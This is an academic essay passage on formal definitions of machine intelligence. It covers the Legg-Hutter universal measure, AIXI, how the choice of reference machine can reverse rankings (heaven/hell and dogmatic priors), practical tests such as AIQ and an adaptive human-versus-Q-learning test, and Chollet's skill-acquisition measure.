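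Legg and Hutter therefore let each environment set the timing of its rewards and cap only the total. The Two Coins Game qualifies if the prize starts at 50 cents and halves each round. A version that pays most of its prize money in later rounds is a separate environment, and it favors the patient explorer.

No symbol in the formula stands for a goal. Legg and Hutter instead reward the behaviour they want, as animal trainers do, because a goal built into the agent would limit it to that goal, and they couldn't assume that every machine would understand an explanation in words. A low score may therefore mean either that the agent couldn't do the task or that it never found out what the task was, a problem familiar from research on animals.

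### Why simpler environments count for more

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, because equal weights above zero would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because they think intelligence includes using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k goes from 1 to 4, but its next number is 58. If simple environments carry most of the weight, an agent that bets on 10 will do better on average than one that bets on 58.

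An agent with a higher score won't do better in every environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes, but the questioner shoots whoever says yes to that one. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. This environment needs a special rule for the thirteenth note, so its description is longer than that of the harmless version, and it counts for less in the score. The lucky player therefore gains less from it than a sensible player gains from the harmless version.

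Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string on a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity because a short program can print 0 a trillion times. To extend the measure to environments, they number all the computable ones and use the complexity of each environment's number. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the score.

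No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would need to know what every shorter program does, and some of those may run forever without our knowing it. The complexity also depends on the choice of reference machine, but the difference between two machines is at most a fixed number of bits, set by the length of the program that makes one imitate the other. A difference of ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

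A complex environment isn't necessarily a difficult one. It might have intricate rules but pay the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5, and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist earns the full reward in the third environment and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns half the reward in all three.

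| | Reward in the first | Reward in the second | Reward in the third | Score | Score if the first and third swap weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.250 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.203 | 0.203 |

The specialist wins whenever the third environment has more than half of the total weight.

### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank several agents, mostly by informal argument because nobody can compute the scores. They rank an agent that acts at random lowest, apart from agents that try to do badly. Deep Blue also scores very low because the rules of chess take many bits to describe, which gives chess a tiny weight. If the rules took 1,000 bits, the weight would be less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter don't prove that Deep Blue would outscore the random agent, and a machine that always took the same action would do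 worse than the random agent in some simple games.

A basic learner ranks above Deep Blue. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise acts at random. This lets it exploit some regularity in a great many environments, but it fails in a game that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time, because the table doesn't include previous actions. A learner that remembers the last two cycles can master this game.

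That learner still can't plan. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, resting at the bottom in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives none, and sliding down in the next cycle gives 16 times the reward for resting in that cycle. An agent that only considers the next reward will usually rest. Always resting yields a total of 1/16, while alternating between climbing and sliding yields 1/3. A learner that looks two rewards ahead will climb, so Legg and Hutter place it higher still.

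More memory isn't an advantage in every environment, though. With ten possible observations and two actions, the basic learner's table has 20 entries, and the table for two cycles has about 400. The larger table takes longer to fill, which is a disadvantage in environments where most of the reward comes early. Legg and Hutter claim only that the longer memory is better in general.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. It weights every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, much as Solomonoff's predictor weights hypotheses. It then works out the possible futures under each environment and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

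A small version of AIXI could work with the same three environments. Suppose that each lasts for two rounds and gives a reward of 0.5 for each correct move. The correct move is always left in the first environment and always right in the other two. The first has a weight of 1/4 and the others have a combined weight of 5/32, so AIXI starts by going left. If it gets no reward, that rules out the first environment, and it goes right. Its score is 0.328, compared with 0.281 for an agent that tries right first. If the first and third environments swap weights, the agent that starts with right scores 0.391, and the original AIXI, which starts with left, scores only 0.219.

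*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. The Legg-Hutter score comes from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence for the measure. No computer could run AIXI, so it doesn't contradict Putnam's argument against universal learners.

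Legg and Hutter leave open where humans would rank. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. They suggest that some learning algorithms might score as high as humans.

### Does an average over everything remove the relativity?

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't single out any particular task or setting, such as chess, school or survival on the savannah. They argue that it is therefore "in no way anthropocentric" and avoids the bias of ordinary intelligence tests, whose designers choose problems that matter to people. They base the formula on computation, which they regard as more fundamental than any culture or species.

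The score is still relative to environments in the existence claim's sense, because an agent's expected reward is always its reward in some environment. The score covers all computable environments, but someone has to choose how much each counts, and the toy case shows that this choice can decide a ranking. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines compared were all simple, but Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the choice can matter far more. In the earlier *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter fix one machine. A score on a stated machine has a definite meaning, so the measure can satisfy the reporting claim, but the ranking claim may still be true.

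The word "average" also suggests a broader test than the formula provides. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would carry about 95% of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. A genius who was bad at very simple things would get a low score. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed leaving out environments below some level of complexity, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that it isn't clear where to set the level, and that a test without simple environments couldn't measure simple agents.

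Success in simple environments may matter more than this suggests, because complex environments often contain simple ones. For example, an environment might behave one way after the agent goes left and a completely different way after it goes right. Its description has to cover both, but the agent meets only one of them. Even so, a few very simple environments determine most of the score, and which ones they are depends on the reference machine.

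### Objections and replies

Nobody can calculate the score. Legg and Hutter answer this objection by saying that they are offering a definition, which doesn't have to be a practical test. They compare their definition to that of randomness. A sequence is random, roughly, if it has no regularities, and no one can check for every possible regularity. But if we defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the ideal and then look for ways to approximate it, for example by testing agents in a large sample of randomly generated environments.

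This is a good reply for the definition itself. But anyone who builds an approximation has to decide how to generate environments and how long to run them, so two approximations might rank the same agents differently.

Other critics object that the formula ignores the time and memory an agent uses. Several of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected, such as Kurzweil's, mention limited resources. Legg and Hutter answer that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency, or intelligence per unit of computing resources, as a separate and important quantity. They add that agents that learn from little data score higher, since slow learners miss rewards.

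The most extreme case is Ned Block's imagined machine, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent works like that, provided it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that a definition that ignores time makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, because a program could just try every possibility. Both sides agree that such a program is useless in practice, but disagree about whether to call it unintelligent or only inefficient.

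The treatment of goals as rewards from the environment is harder to defend, because when a person burns a finger, the pain arises inside the person. Legg and Hutter accept this, but they can't give the agent control of its own rewards, because the perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward and do nothing else. They say a more accurate model would have an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the environment and issues rewards. For simplicity, they include the goal system in the environment. In their theory, intelligence relative to an environment is therefore also relative to a goal, and two people in the same room who want different things are in different environments.

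### A test that anyone can stop

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe changed Legg and Hutter's scheme in several ways because they wanted a practical test that would work for a person, an ape or a program of any speed, and that would give a better estimate the longer it ran.

Legg and Hutter exclude environments in which the agent's actions make no difference to its rewards, since every agent would score the same in them. An environment must never reach a point after which every course of action earns the same reward. Draughts fails this condition because some positions are lost whatever the player does, but it would pass if a loss after 45 moves counted as better than a loss after 25.

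They also drop the cap on total reward, because the cap encourages haste when most environments would give the bulk of their reward early. Instead, each reward lies between −1 and 1, and a random agent must average zero. In one example, a robot sees three cells, one holding a white ball and another a black ball, and presses one of three buttons. It earns 1 if the button matches the white ball's cell, −1 if it matches the black ball's, and 0 if it matches the empty cell. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball is never there, so always pressing the first button averages 0.5. Always pressing the second or the third averages −0.25, pressing at random averages 0, and always pressing the button for the white ball's cell averages 1.

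They replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable version, which adds the length of the environment's program to the logarithm of its longest response time within a set number of steps. An environment that takes hours to respond therefore counts as more complex than one that has a program of the same length but responds at once.

The test then runs as follows.

1. Begin at complexity level 1, with a time limit of one microsecond.
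2. Choose an environment at about the current level that the agent hasn't yet met.
3. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and record its average reward, R.
4. Multiply the level by 1 + R/2, so that success leads to harder environments and failure to easier ones.
5. Increase the time limit by half and go back to step 2.

The score is the average of all the values of R up to the point when someone stops the test. At level 4, an agent with an average reward of 0.6 moves up to level 5.2, and one with −0.5 drops to level 3. An agent can't raise its score by failing on purpose to return to easier environments, because the negative rewards count too. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also had to deal with agents that stop acting after a lucky start. If an agent makes ten moves in the first half of the time and then does nothing, only the first five count.

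Speed still affects the score. The time limit starts at a microsecond and takes 34 increases to reach about a second. The first 35 rounds last only three seconds altogether, so a person can do almost nothing in them and scores about zero. If she then averages 0.5 over the next ten rounds, her overall score is 0.11, which is lower than that of a fast program that averages 0.3 throughout. She would overtake the program if the test went on long enough. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept this and say that the time available for the test determines how much speed matters. Like the Legg-Hutter score, the result also depends on a reference machine, although they expect longer tests to reduce the machine's influence.

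### Twenty people and a simple program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version that doesn't adapt to the agent or take account of speed. They tested 20 PhD students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50, and Q-learning, a standard learning program. It keeps a table estimating how much reward each action will lead to in each situation, and corrects the estimates as it goes.

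Each test had seven exercises, in spaces of three to nine cells, for a total of 350 moves. Two characters called Good and Evil moved from cell to cell in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards behind it, and Evil left negative ones. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and had to work out which character was which. The people and the program all took the same exercises.

| | Average reward | Standard deviation | Correlation between complexity and reward |
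|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 | −0.26 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 | −0.44 |

A random agent would average about zero, so both the program and the people had learned something. The difference between their scores wasn't statistically significant, but with so few people, that doesn't prove they were equally good. Based on the reported statistics, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.09 in the program's favour or 0.05 in the people's favour.

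Insa-Cabrera and colleagues helped the program by tuning its two main parameters, trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each on random environments of various sizes and complexities. They considered most of their simplifications favourable to Q-learning, but didn't think the simplifications explained the result. In their view Q-learning isn't very intelligent, so a test on which it matches university staff isn't general enough. They also doubted that harder exercises would help, because people had found some of the most complex patterns very difficult.

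They suspected that the weights caused the problem. A distribution that favours short programs mostly produces simple patterns, and even its complex environments allow little rich interaction. They wanted to give more weight to environments in which agents build on what they already know, deal with other agents and get a response to what they do.

This is reasonable, but it gives up part of the measure's appeal, which was that its formula did not depend on human concerns. Anyone who calls the result wrong must already believe that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, and the evidence for that comes from conversation, science, cooking and other activities in environments that people care about. A strict defender of the Legg-Hutter score could reply that the experiment had revealed something surprising about people, as Legg and Hutter had suggested it might. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues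 instead judged the weights by whether they gave a sensible ranking.

A follow-up paper, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), tests several learning programs in environments where they have to cooperate or compete with other agents of varying intelligence. An agent's score in such a test can depend on how intelligent the other agents are, so a full description of the environment has to include them.

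## How the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking

The Legg-Hutter score gives simple environments the most weight, and the reference machine determines which environments are simple. Changing the machine increases a predictor's total error by at most a fixed amount, but it can move an agent that chooses actions from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

### What a different machine costs a predictor

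Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much a string's simplicity can depend on the choice of machine. If a string records a million coin tosses as bits, an ordinary universal machine almost certainly has no program for it that is much shorter than the string, so the string's weight is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints the string when its program is just 0. If a program begins with 1, this machine ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. It can still run every program, so it is universal too, but it gives the string a weight of more than one half.

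A predictor based on the second machine starts out expecting those coin tosses. If the sequence is different, it stops expecting them at the first bit that doesn't match. Every ordinary program is only one bit longer on the second machine, so the predictor's total logarithmic loss is at most 1 more than an ordinary predictor's. If the sequence is the coin tosses, the ordinary predictor's loss may be about a million higher, but the gap stops growing.

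*Realism about the external world* gives this as the reason why theorists usually treat the choice of machine as insignificant.

According to the same 2026 paper, they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) warns that a poor enough choice of machine can make the bound on a predictor's errors as large as you like.

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only what follows from the action it took, and it may not get another chance. For example, someone who wrongly trusts the ice to hold may not survive to try again, unlike someone who loses a bet on a coin toss.

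### Heaven and hell

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) formalized this difference in a series of theorems. They discount later rewards and scale the totals so that every score lies between 0 and 1. They call an environment "heaven" if it gives a reward of 1 forever and "hell" if it gives 0 forever.

The theorems depend on a simple change to the weights that any universal machine gives to the computable environments. The change shrinks all the weights by the same factor and gives the weight this frees to a single environment. Every environment still has some weight, and some universal machine gives exactly these new weights.

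Suppose the favoured environment has two possible first actions, α, which leads to heaven, and β, which leads to hell. Leike and Hutter give this environment 0.999 of the weight and leave 0.001 for everything else. Whatever a policy does after its first move, it scores more than 0.999 if that move is α and less than 0.001 if it is β.

Suppose a good learner scores 0.9 on the original machine and happens to begin with β. Another policy begins with α, then acts at random, and scores 0.5.

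| | Original weights | α leads to heaven | β leads to heaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good learner, begins with β | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |
| Random policy, begins with α | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |

The same thing can happen to AIXI. Once we know which action AIXI takes first on one machine, we can choose a new machine, giving nearly all the weight to an environment that sends agents to hell if they start with that action and to heaven otherwise. The original AIXI then scores close to 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. The top-ranked agent is now the AIXI based on the new machine, which would expect this and start with a different action.

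Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already found a version of this problem. He described a machine on which the one-bit program "1" runs an environment of his choice, giving that environment a weight of one half. Every other working program must begin with a long row of 0s. If the row has 11 0s, all the other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001, so an agent's score is almost exactly half its reward in the chosen environment. Hibbard also pointed out that one could build the chosen environment from a table of AIXI's first moves and have it reward some other agent.

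### An agent that never learns better

In the heaven-and-hell case, the agent cannot know which action is safe. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" is more worrying because it keeps an agent from learning something it could easily check.

For any computable policy, such as always pressing the left of two buttons, we can describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives the lowest possible reward forever once the agent deviates. We can then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 1,000 times as much weight as all ordinary environments combined.

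Suppose AIXI starts with these weights and expects an average reward of 0.2 from pressing left. It assigns odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of pressing right leading to hell. Even if pressing right would otherwise earn the maximum of 1 forever, its expected value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, so AIXI presses left.

The threatening environment behaves exactly like the ordinary one until AIXI presses right, so pressing left gives AIXI no evidence about the threat, and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1. AIXI learns to predict the rewards for pressing left, and it will try right if it comes to expect less than about 0.001 from left. Otherwise it keeps pressing left, even if the right button is harmless and would give five times the reward.

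Leike and Hutter give an example in which AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows it and averages 1/3, less than it would get by guessing. An AIXI that maximized only its next reward would do well at this task, because a threat about the distant future wouldn't affect its choices.

### Any policy can come first

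It follows from the dogmatic prior that, for any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which AIXI imitates that policy so closely that the two earn almost the same reward in every environment. If the policy is terrible, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on the ordinary measure.

We can also use the dogmatic machine for the measure itself. AIXI has the highest score on that machine, and it does almost exactly what the chosen policy does, so the policy's score must be almost the highest too. The policy could be to do nothing at all. (The highest score on such a machine needn't be anywhere near 1.)

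Pareto optimality requires no weights on environments, but it does not distinguish between agents. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is. If two policies ever act differently, some environment leads them to the point where their actions first differ, then rewards one forever and punishes the other.

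The self-correcting thermostat came first under every weighting of its two rooms, but it can lose in a third. This room has an old boiler that lights only after two "on" commands in a row and then keeps the room warm for good. If an "off" follows the first "on", the boiler breaks. The ordinary thermostat sends "on" after each of its first two cold readings and earns 1 in every later cycle. The self-correcting one sends "on", gets a cold reading, and then sends "off", because it is built to respond to that reading as if the wires were crossed. This breaks the boiler, so the thermostat never earns anything. On the long-run averages, the self-correcting thermostat ranks below the ordinary one overall if the boiler room has more than half the weight of the miswired room.

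The choice of reference machine can therefore reverse the Legg-Hutter ranking of any two policies that ever act differently at a point where later rewards still count. This doesn't show how often the machines people would actually choose disagree.

### Looking for a natural machine

The obvious objection is that these machines were designed to produce the reversal. Legg and Hutter had suggested limiting the reference machine's complexity, measured by how many states and symbols it has. That would exclude a machine with a million coin tosses built in, but someone still has to choose the limit and the way of describing machines.

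Müller tried to make "natural" precise by asking how easily machines can imitate each other. His rigged machine imitates the ordinary one if we put a single 1 in front of the program, but the ordinary machine can imitate the rigged one only if we supply the million coin tosses. He therefore imagined a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit, and the walk moves to whichever machine it behaves like from then on, which may be the same one. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares could serve as weights, and the rigged machines should get very little weight.

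The shares don't exist, because Müller found an endless series of universal machines, each of which turns into the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters the series may never come back. He compares this to a computer virus, because each machine mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

Müller also argues, more generally, that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail, because mathematics gives no reason to prefer one way of describing things over another. To measure the complexity of a box of gas, for example, we must first describe the gas in bits. We might list all the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round, and the description that is simpler on one machine may be more complicated on another.

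Averaging over universal machines doesn't avoid the choice of reference machine either. Young proves that a weighted average of the predictions from all of them equals the predictions of some single universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

People could still agree on a machine without proving that it is the right one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", an option people can converge on because it stands out. Everyone could keep writing programs in their favourite language and use an interpreter to translate them for the common machine. The paper proposes this for a theory of prediction, where agreement keeps the constants small. An agreed machine would also give the Legg-Hutter score a definite meaning, but another machine might still reverse the ranking.

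### Short translations in both directions

Another proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some trusted machine can each run the other's programs after reading a short translating program, or compiler. This would exclude Müller's rigged machine, because an ordinary machine could run its programs only with a compiler that contained the million coin tosses.

It would also exclude one of Leike and Hutter's own examples, a machine that makes every policy equally good for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of cycles. The machine reads one random bit per cycle to decide whether to swap the agent's two possible actions, so each action is equally likely to have its own effect or the other's. This takes one extra bit per cycle, so for an agent with a lifetime of a million cycles, the compiler can be up to a million bits long.

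The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. Suppose AIXI keeps following the policy as long as doing so is worth more than 0.001, as in the example with the two buttons. A 10-bit compiler is then enough to run ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine, because 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000. The compiler in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and the number 0.001, but that description can be short if the policy is "do nothing".

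An interpreter for one everyday programming language written in another usually takes at least hundreds of bits. A limit strict enough to exclude a 10-bit compiler would therefore exclude most pairs of languages that programmers consider natural. Leike and Hutter add that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone has to choose the trusted machine.

### Practice and exploration

The test may be unfair because the agent doesn't know what kind of world to expect. Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a very powerful agent such as AIXI will score well on any reference machine if it can first practise on sample environments.

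Practice solves the heaven-and-hell case, because an agent that chose β and got nothing could choose α in the next practice round and be ready for the real test. But a dogmatic agent would press left during practice too, and accept a reward of 0.2.

*Responses to all criticisms of aixi*, a defence of AIXI as a model for research, suggests a remedy.

According to the essay, giving AIXI a suitable record of actions and results can correct its mistakes. If the record shows that someone pressed right and earned a reward, it contradicts the threatening environment's prediction, and that environment loses all its weight.

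That removes one dogma but not every possible one. Another prior could predict hell only for departures that come after the record ends, and AIXI would have no evidence against it. The essay accepts that a choice of machine builds in some knowledge, and it regards AIXI's refusal to take apparently terrible risks as reasonable. This seems right about the agent, since someone nearly certain that a button would kill them would be sensible not to press it. But on this view the ranking still depends on what the machine builds in.

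Tor Lattimore took the opposite approach by making the agent explore more. Averaged over time, the gap between his agent's prospects and the best available ones shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whichever reference machine is used. Leike and Hutter point out that the agent has to try things it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because once there is no way out, no agent could do better.

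More recent work mostly acknowledges the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the Legg-Hutter score as a formal definition of intelligence, but claims only that no agent beats AIXI on average under the given prior.

### Weights from our own universe

We might be able to set the weights from observation if we can't derive them from mathematics. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post, objects that the score tests agents in worlds we already know aren't ours. It suggests starting with the simplicity weights and updating them on data from our universe.

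Hibbard reached a similar view by proving a no-free-lunch theorem for agents. He considered environments that have a limited number of states and never repeat one, and gave equal weight to all environments of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. He argued that the real universe never repeats a state either, much as Putnam assumed about his rock, so a useful measure has to favour environments whose past helps predict their future. He proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numbers and arithmetic, because physical quantities mostly change smoothly and an agent can learn from cases that are similar but not identical.

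*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting those environments as they are. The weights could instead be based on data.

This is probably the best of the replies for ordinary purposes, and a theorem supports it for prediction. Young's method starts with some weight on every universal machine and shifts the weights as it sees more example sequences. Its average excess error falls to zero as the number of sequences grows. But data can't separate environments that agree about everything so far, so the data help only if the original weights were reasonable. If those weights strongly favour a world that is just like ours until an agent tries something new, and then becomes hell, that world will still have much more weight than ours after updating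 on our history.

This also changes what the score measures, from an agent's success across all computable worlds to how well the agent would do in worlds like this one, which is what most people want to know.

Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence, made the choice of weights part of his definition of intelligence. A comment on *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* quotes him defining "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to stated prior distributions over both. A second version divides this ability by the computing resources the agent uses.

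Goertzel's definition satisfies the reporting claim because it treats a score without its distributions as incomplete. Anyone can still choose strange distributions, but they have to disclose them, and readers can decide whether they care about the result.

### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness built a practical version of the score, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), and used it to test how much the choice of reference machine matters. Their machine runs BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, which move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number in a cell, read, write, and mark the beginning and end of a loop. They added a ninth symbol that writes a random number, so that environments could involve chance.

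The test works as follows.

1. Generate a BF program at random. Longer programs are less likely to come up, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate their complexity.
2. In each cycle, put the agent's recent actions on the input tape and run the program. Its first output is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next is the observation.
3. Discard the program if it takes more than 1,000 steps in any cycle. About 90% of programs stay within the limit.
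4. Run each program twice, once with all its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.
5. Repeat with many programs and average the agent's total rewards.

In the main comparison, each cell held one of five symbols, and most agents were tested on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 cycles in each environment, the random agent ranked last. An agent that tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations was second to last. Three versions of Q-learning ranked above it, with the more sophisticated versions doing better. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI, ranked first.

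With fewer cycles, the other agents kept their order but MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complicated model of the world takes longer to learn. The ranking therefore depended on test length even with a single reference machine.

Legg and Veness then made small changes to the machine, using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of five and swapping the reward and the observation on the output tape. The results were much the same, which is encouraging, but these changes are much milder than adding a threat of hell. The agents were also unusually easy to rank. One version of Q-learning includes a simpler version as a special case, and Legg and Veness searched for each agent's best settings, so the more general version should hardly ever do worse.

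They call the result "one data point", but BF was the first and only machine they tried, so it is less likely to be an unusually favourable one. They also expected different kinds of machine to favour different abilities. A machine like the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one like Prolog would favour logical rules. A machine with three-dimensional space and simple physics would be closer to real life but much harder to build. Running the same agents on several of these machines would test the ranking claim better than adjusting BF further.

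### Does software have any intelligence of its own?

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) draws a more radical conclusion from Leike and Hutter's theorems. He writes a program's performance informally as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₃ is the world in which it acts. The world responds only to what the interpreter does with the software. Bennett therefore argues that any claim about the performance of f₁ alone is subjective, and that the idea of intelligent software is flawed.

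Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism". René Descartes thought that an immaterial mind controls the body through a small gland in the brain, and Bennett thinks researchers have treated software like that mind and the interpreter like the gland. In his alternative, an intelligent system is part of its environment from the start. A task consists of possible inputs and the correct ways to complete them, and learning means finding a policy that fits the examples so far. Bennett prefers the "weakest" policy that fits, the one that rules out the fewest possibilities, whereas AIXI relies on the shortest description. He reports experiments in which weak policies generalised at 110% to 500% of the rate of simple ones.

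This removes the dependence on how long a program is in some language, but it still requires a task distribution. Bennett's proof that weakness is the best guide assumes that all tasks in a given system are equally likely. He argues that any other weighting would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But equal weights are also a choice, an objection Sterkenburg and Grünwald made to Wolpert. Reaching Bennett's upper limit on intelligence would also require searching infinitely many possible ways to build the system.

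Bennett is right that a string of bits does nothing by itself. In Müller's example, the program 0 prints a million coin tosses on one machine but not on another. This resembles the free choice of interpretation in the rock arguments, and the reply is similar. The coin tosses are in Müller's machine rather than the program, just as Ada's day is in Moravec's playbook rather than the clock. An ordinary computer, by contrast, can't play chess without a chess program. Once we specify the computer, what the program does is no longer a matter of interpretation.

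Leike and Hutter's theorems take a policy as given, which settles what the agent does after any history and how much reward it can expect in each environment. Changing the reference machine for the score changes only how much each environment counts. People can therefore agree about everything the agent would do in every possible environment and still disagree about how intelligent it is. This differs from Putnam's rock, where people disagree about whether there is an agent at all.

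## Chollet's measure with a declared scope, and the ARC tests

If every way of weighting environments favours some agents over others, a researcher can openly choose a range of tasks and justify the choice. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, did this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. "All intelligence is relative to a scope of application," he writes. He thinks it makes sense to compare two systems only if they share a scope and start with similar knowledge.

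### Why skill isn't enough

Chollet separates intelligence from skill because developers can give a system as much skill as they like without making it better at learning. They can build in the knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue. Chollet says that if an engineer solves an IQ-test question and writes the solution into a program, only the engineer has shown intelligence.

Developers can also supply huge amounts of practice. A table could store the right move for millions of situations in a video game and treat each new situation like the most similar one it contains. With enough entries, it could master the game but would be useless at anything else. OpenAI trained a program called Five on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

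High skill is better evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things.

### Two learners with the same skill

In simplified form, each task contributes this amount to a system's score:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The score is the average over the tasks in the scope, weighted by how much people value each task. A learner that reaches the required skill only some of the time gets less credit.

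Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. All three depend on the shortest program that does the task well enough, which we can call the solution. Priors are the fraction of the solution's information that the learner already has. Experience is the relevant information in the training that the learner doesn't yet have, added up over every step and divided by the solution's complexity.

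Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution still missing when we have the untrained learner and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. Suppose the training examples label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it gets a test value of −0.1 wrong if the correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. If the shortest rule for the training examples also passes the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to any learner's score.

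Suppose two programs learn a board game whose solution contains 100 bits of information, and both know 20 of those bits at the start. Training consists of ten hints worth 8 bits each, repeated in the same order. The fast learner remembers each hint the first time it appears, while the slow learner remembers it only the tenth time. They end up equally skilled. For simplicity, let the skill and value both be 1 and the generalisation difficulty 0.4.

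| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of training needed | 10 | 100 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 8 |
| Score | 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.40 | 0.4 / 8.2 ≈ 0.05 |

If the fast learner went through the other 90 steps, its score would stay the same, because the hints would no longer be new to it. A program whose developer had built in the whole solution would score zero, however well it played, because it would have nothing left to learn.

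This comparison covers only one game. If the slow learner were quicker at another game, their order would depend on how much each game counted, so the ranking claim applies to Chollet's measure too. The measure also needs a reference machine, and the choice of machine is more worrying here than it was for predictors, because Chollet's formula divides one complexity by another. On a machine that had this game's solution as a one-bit program, all the fractions could change. Chollet doesn't calculate the formula for any real system, and he offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only true one.

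*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) praises the definition but doubts that it captures everything people mean by intelligence. An elderly judge might be slow to learn new games and still decide difficult cases wisely. Many people would consider this intelligence, although Chollet would call it skill.

### Knowledge that people are born with

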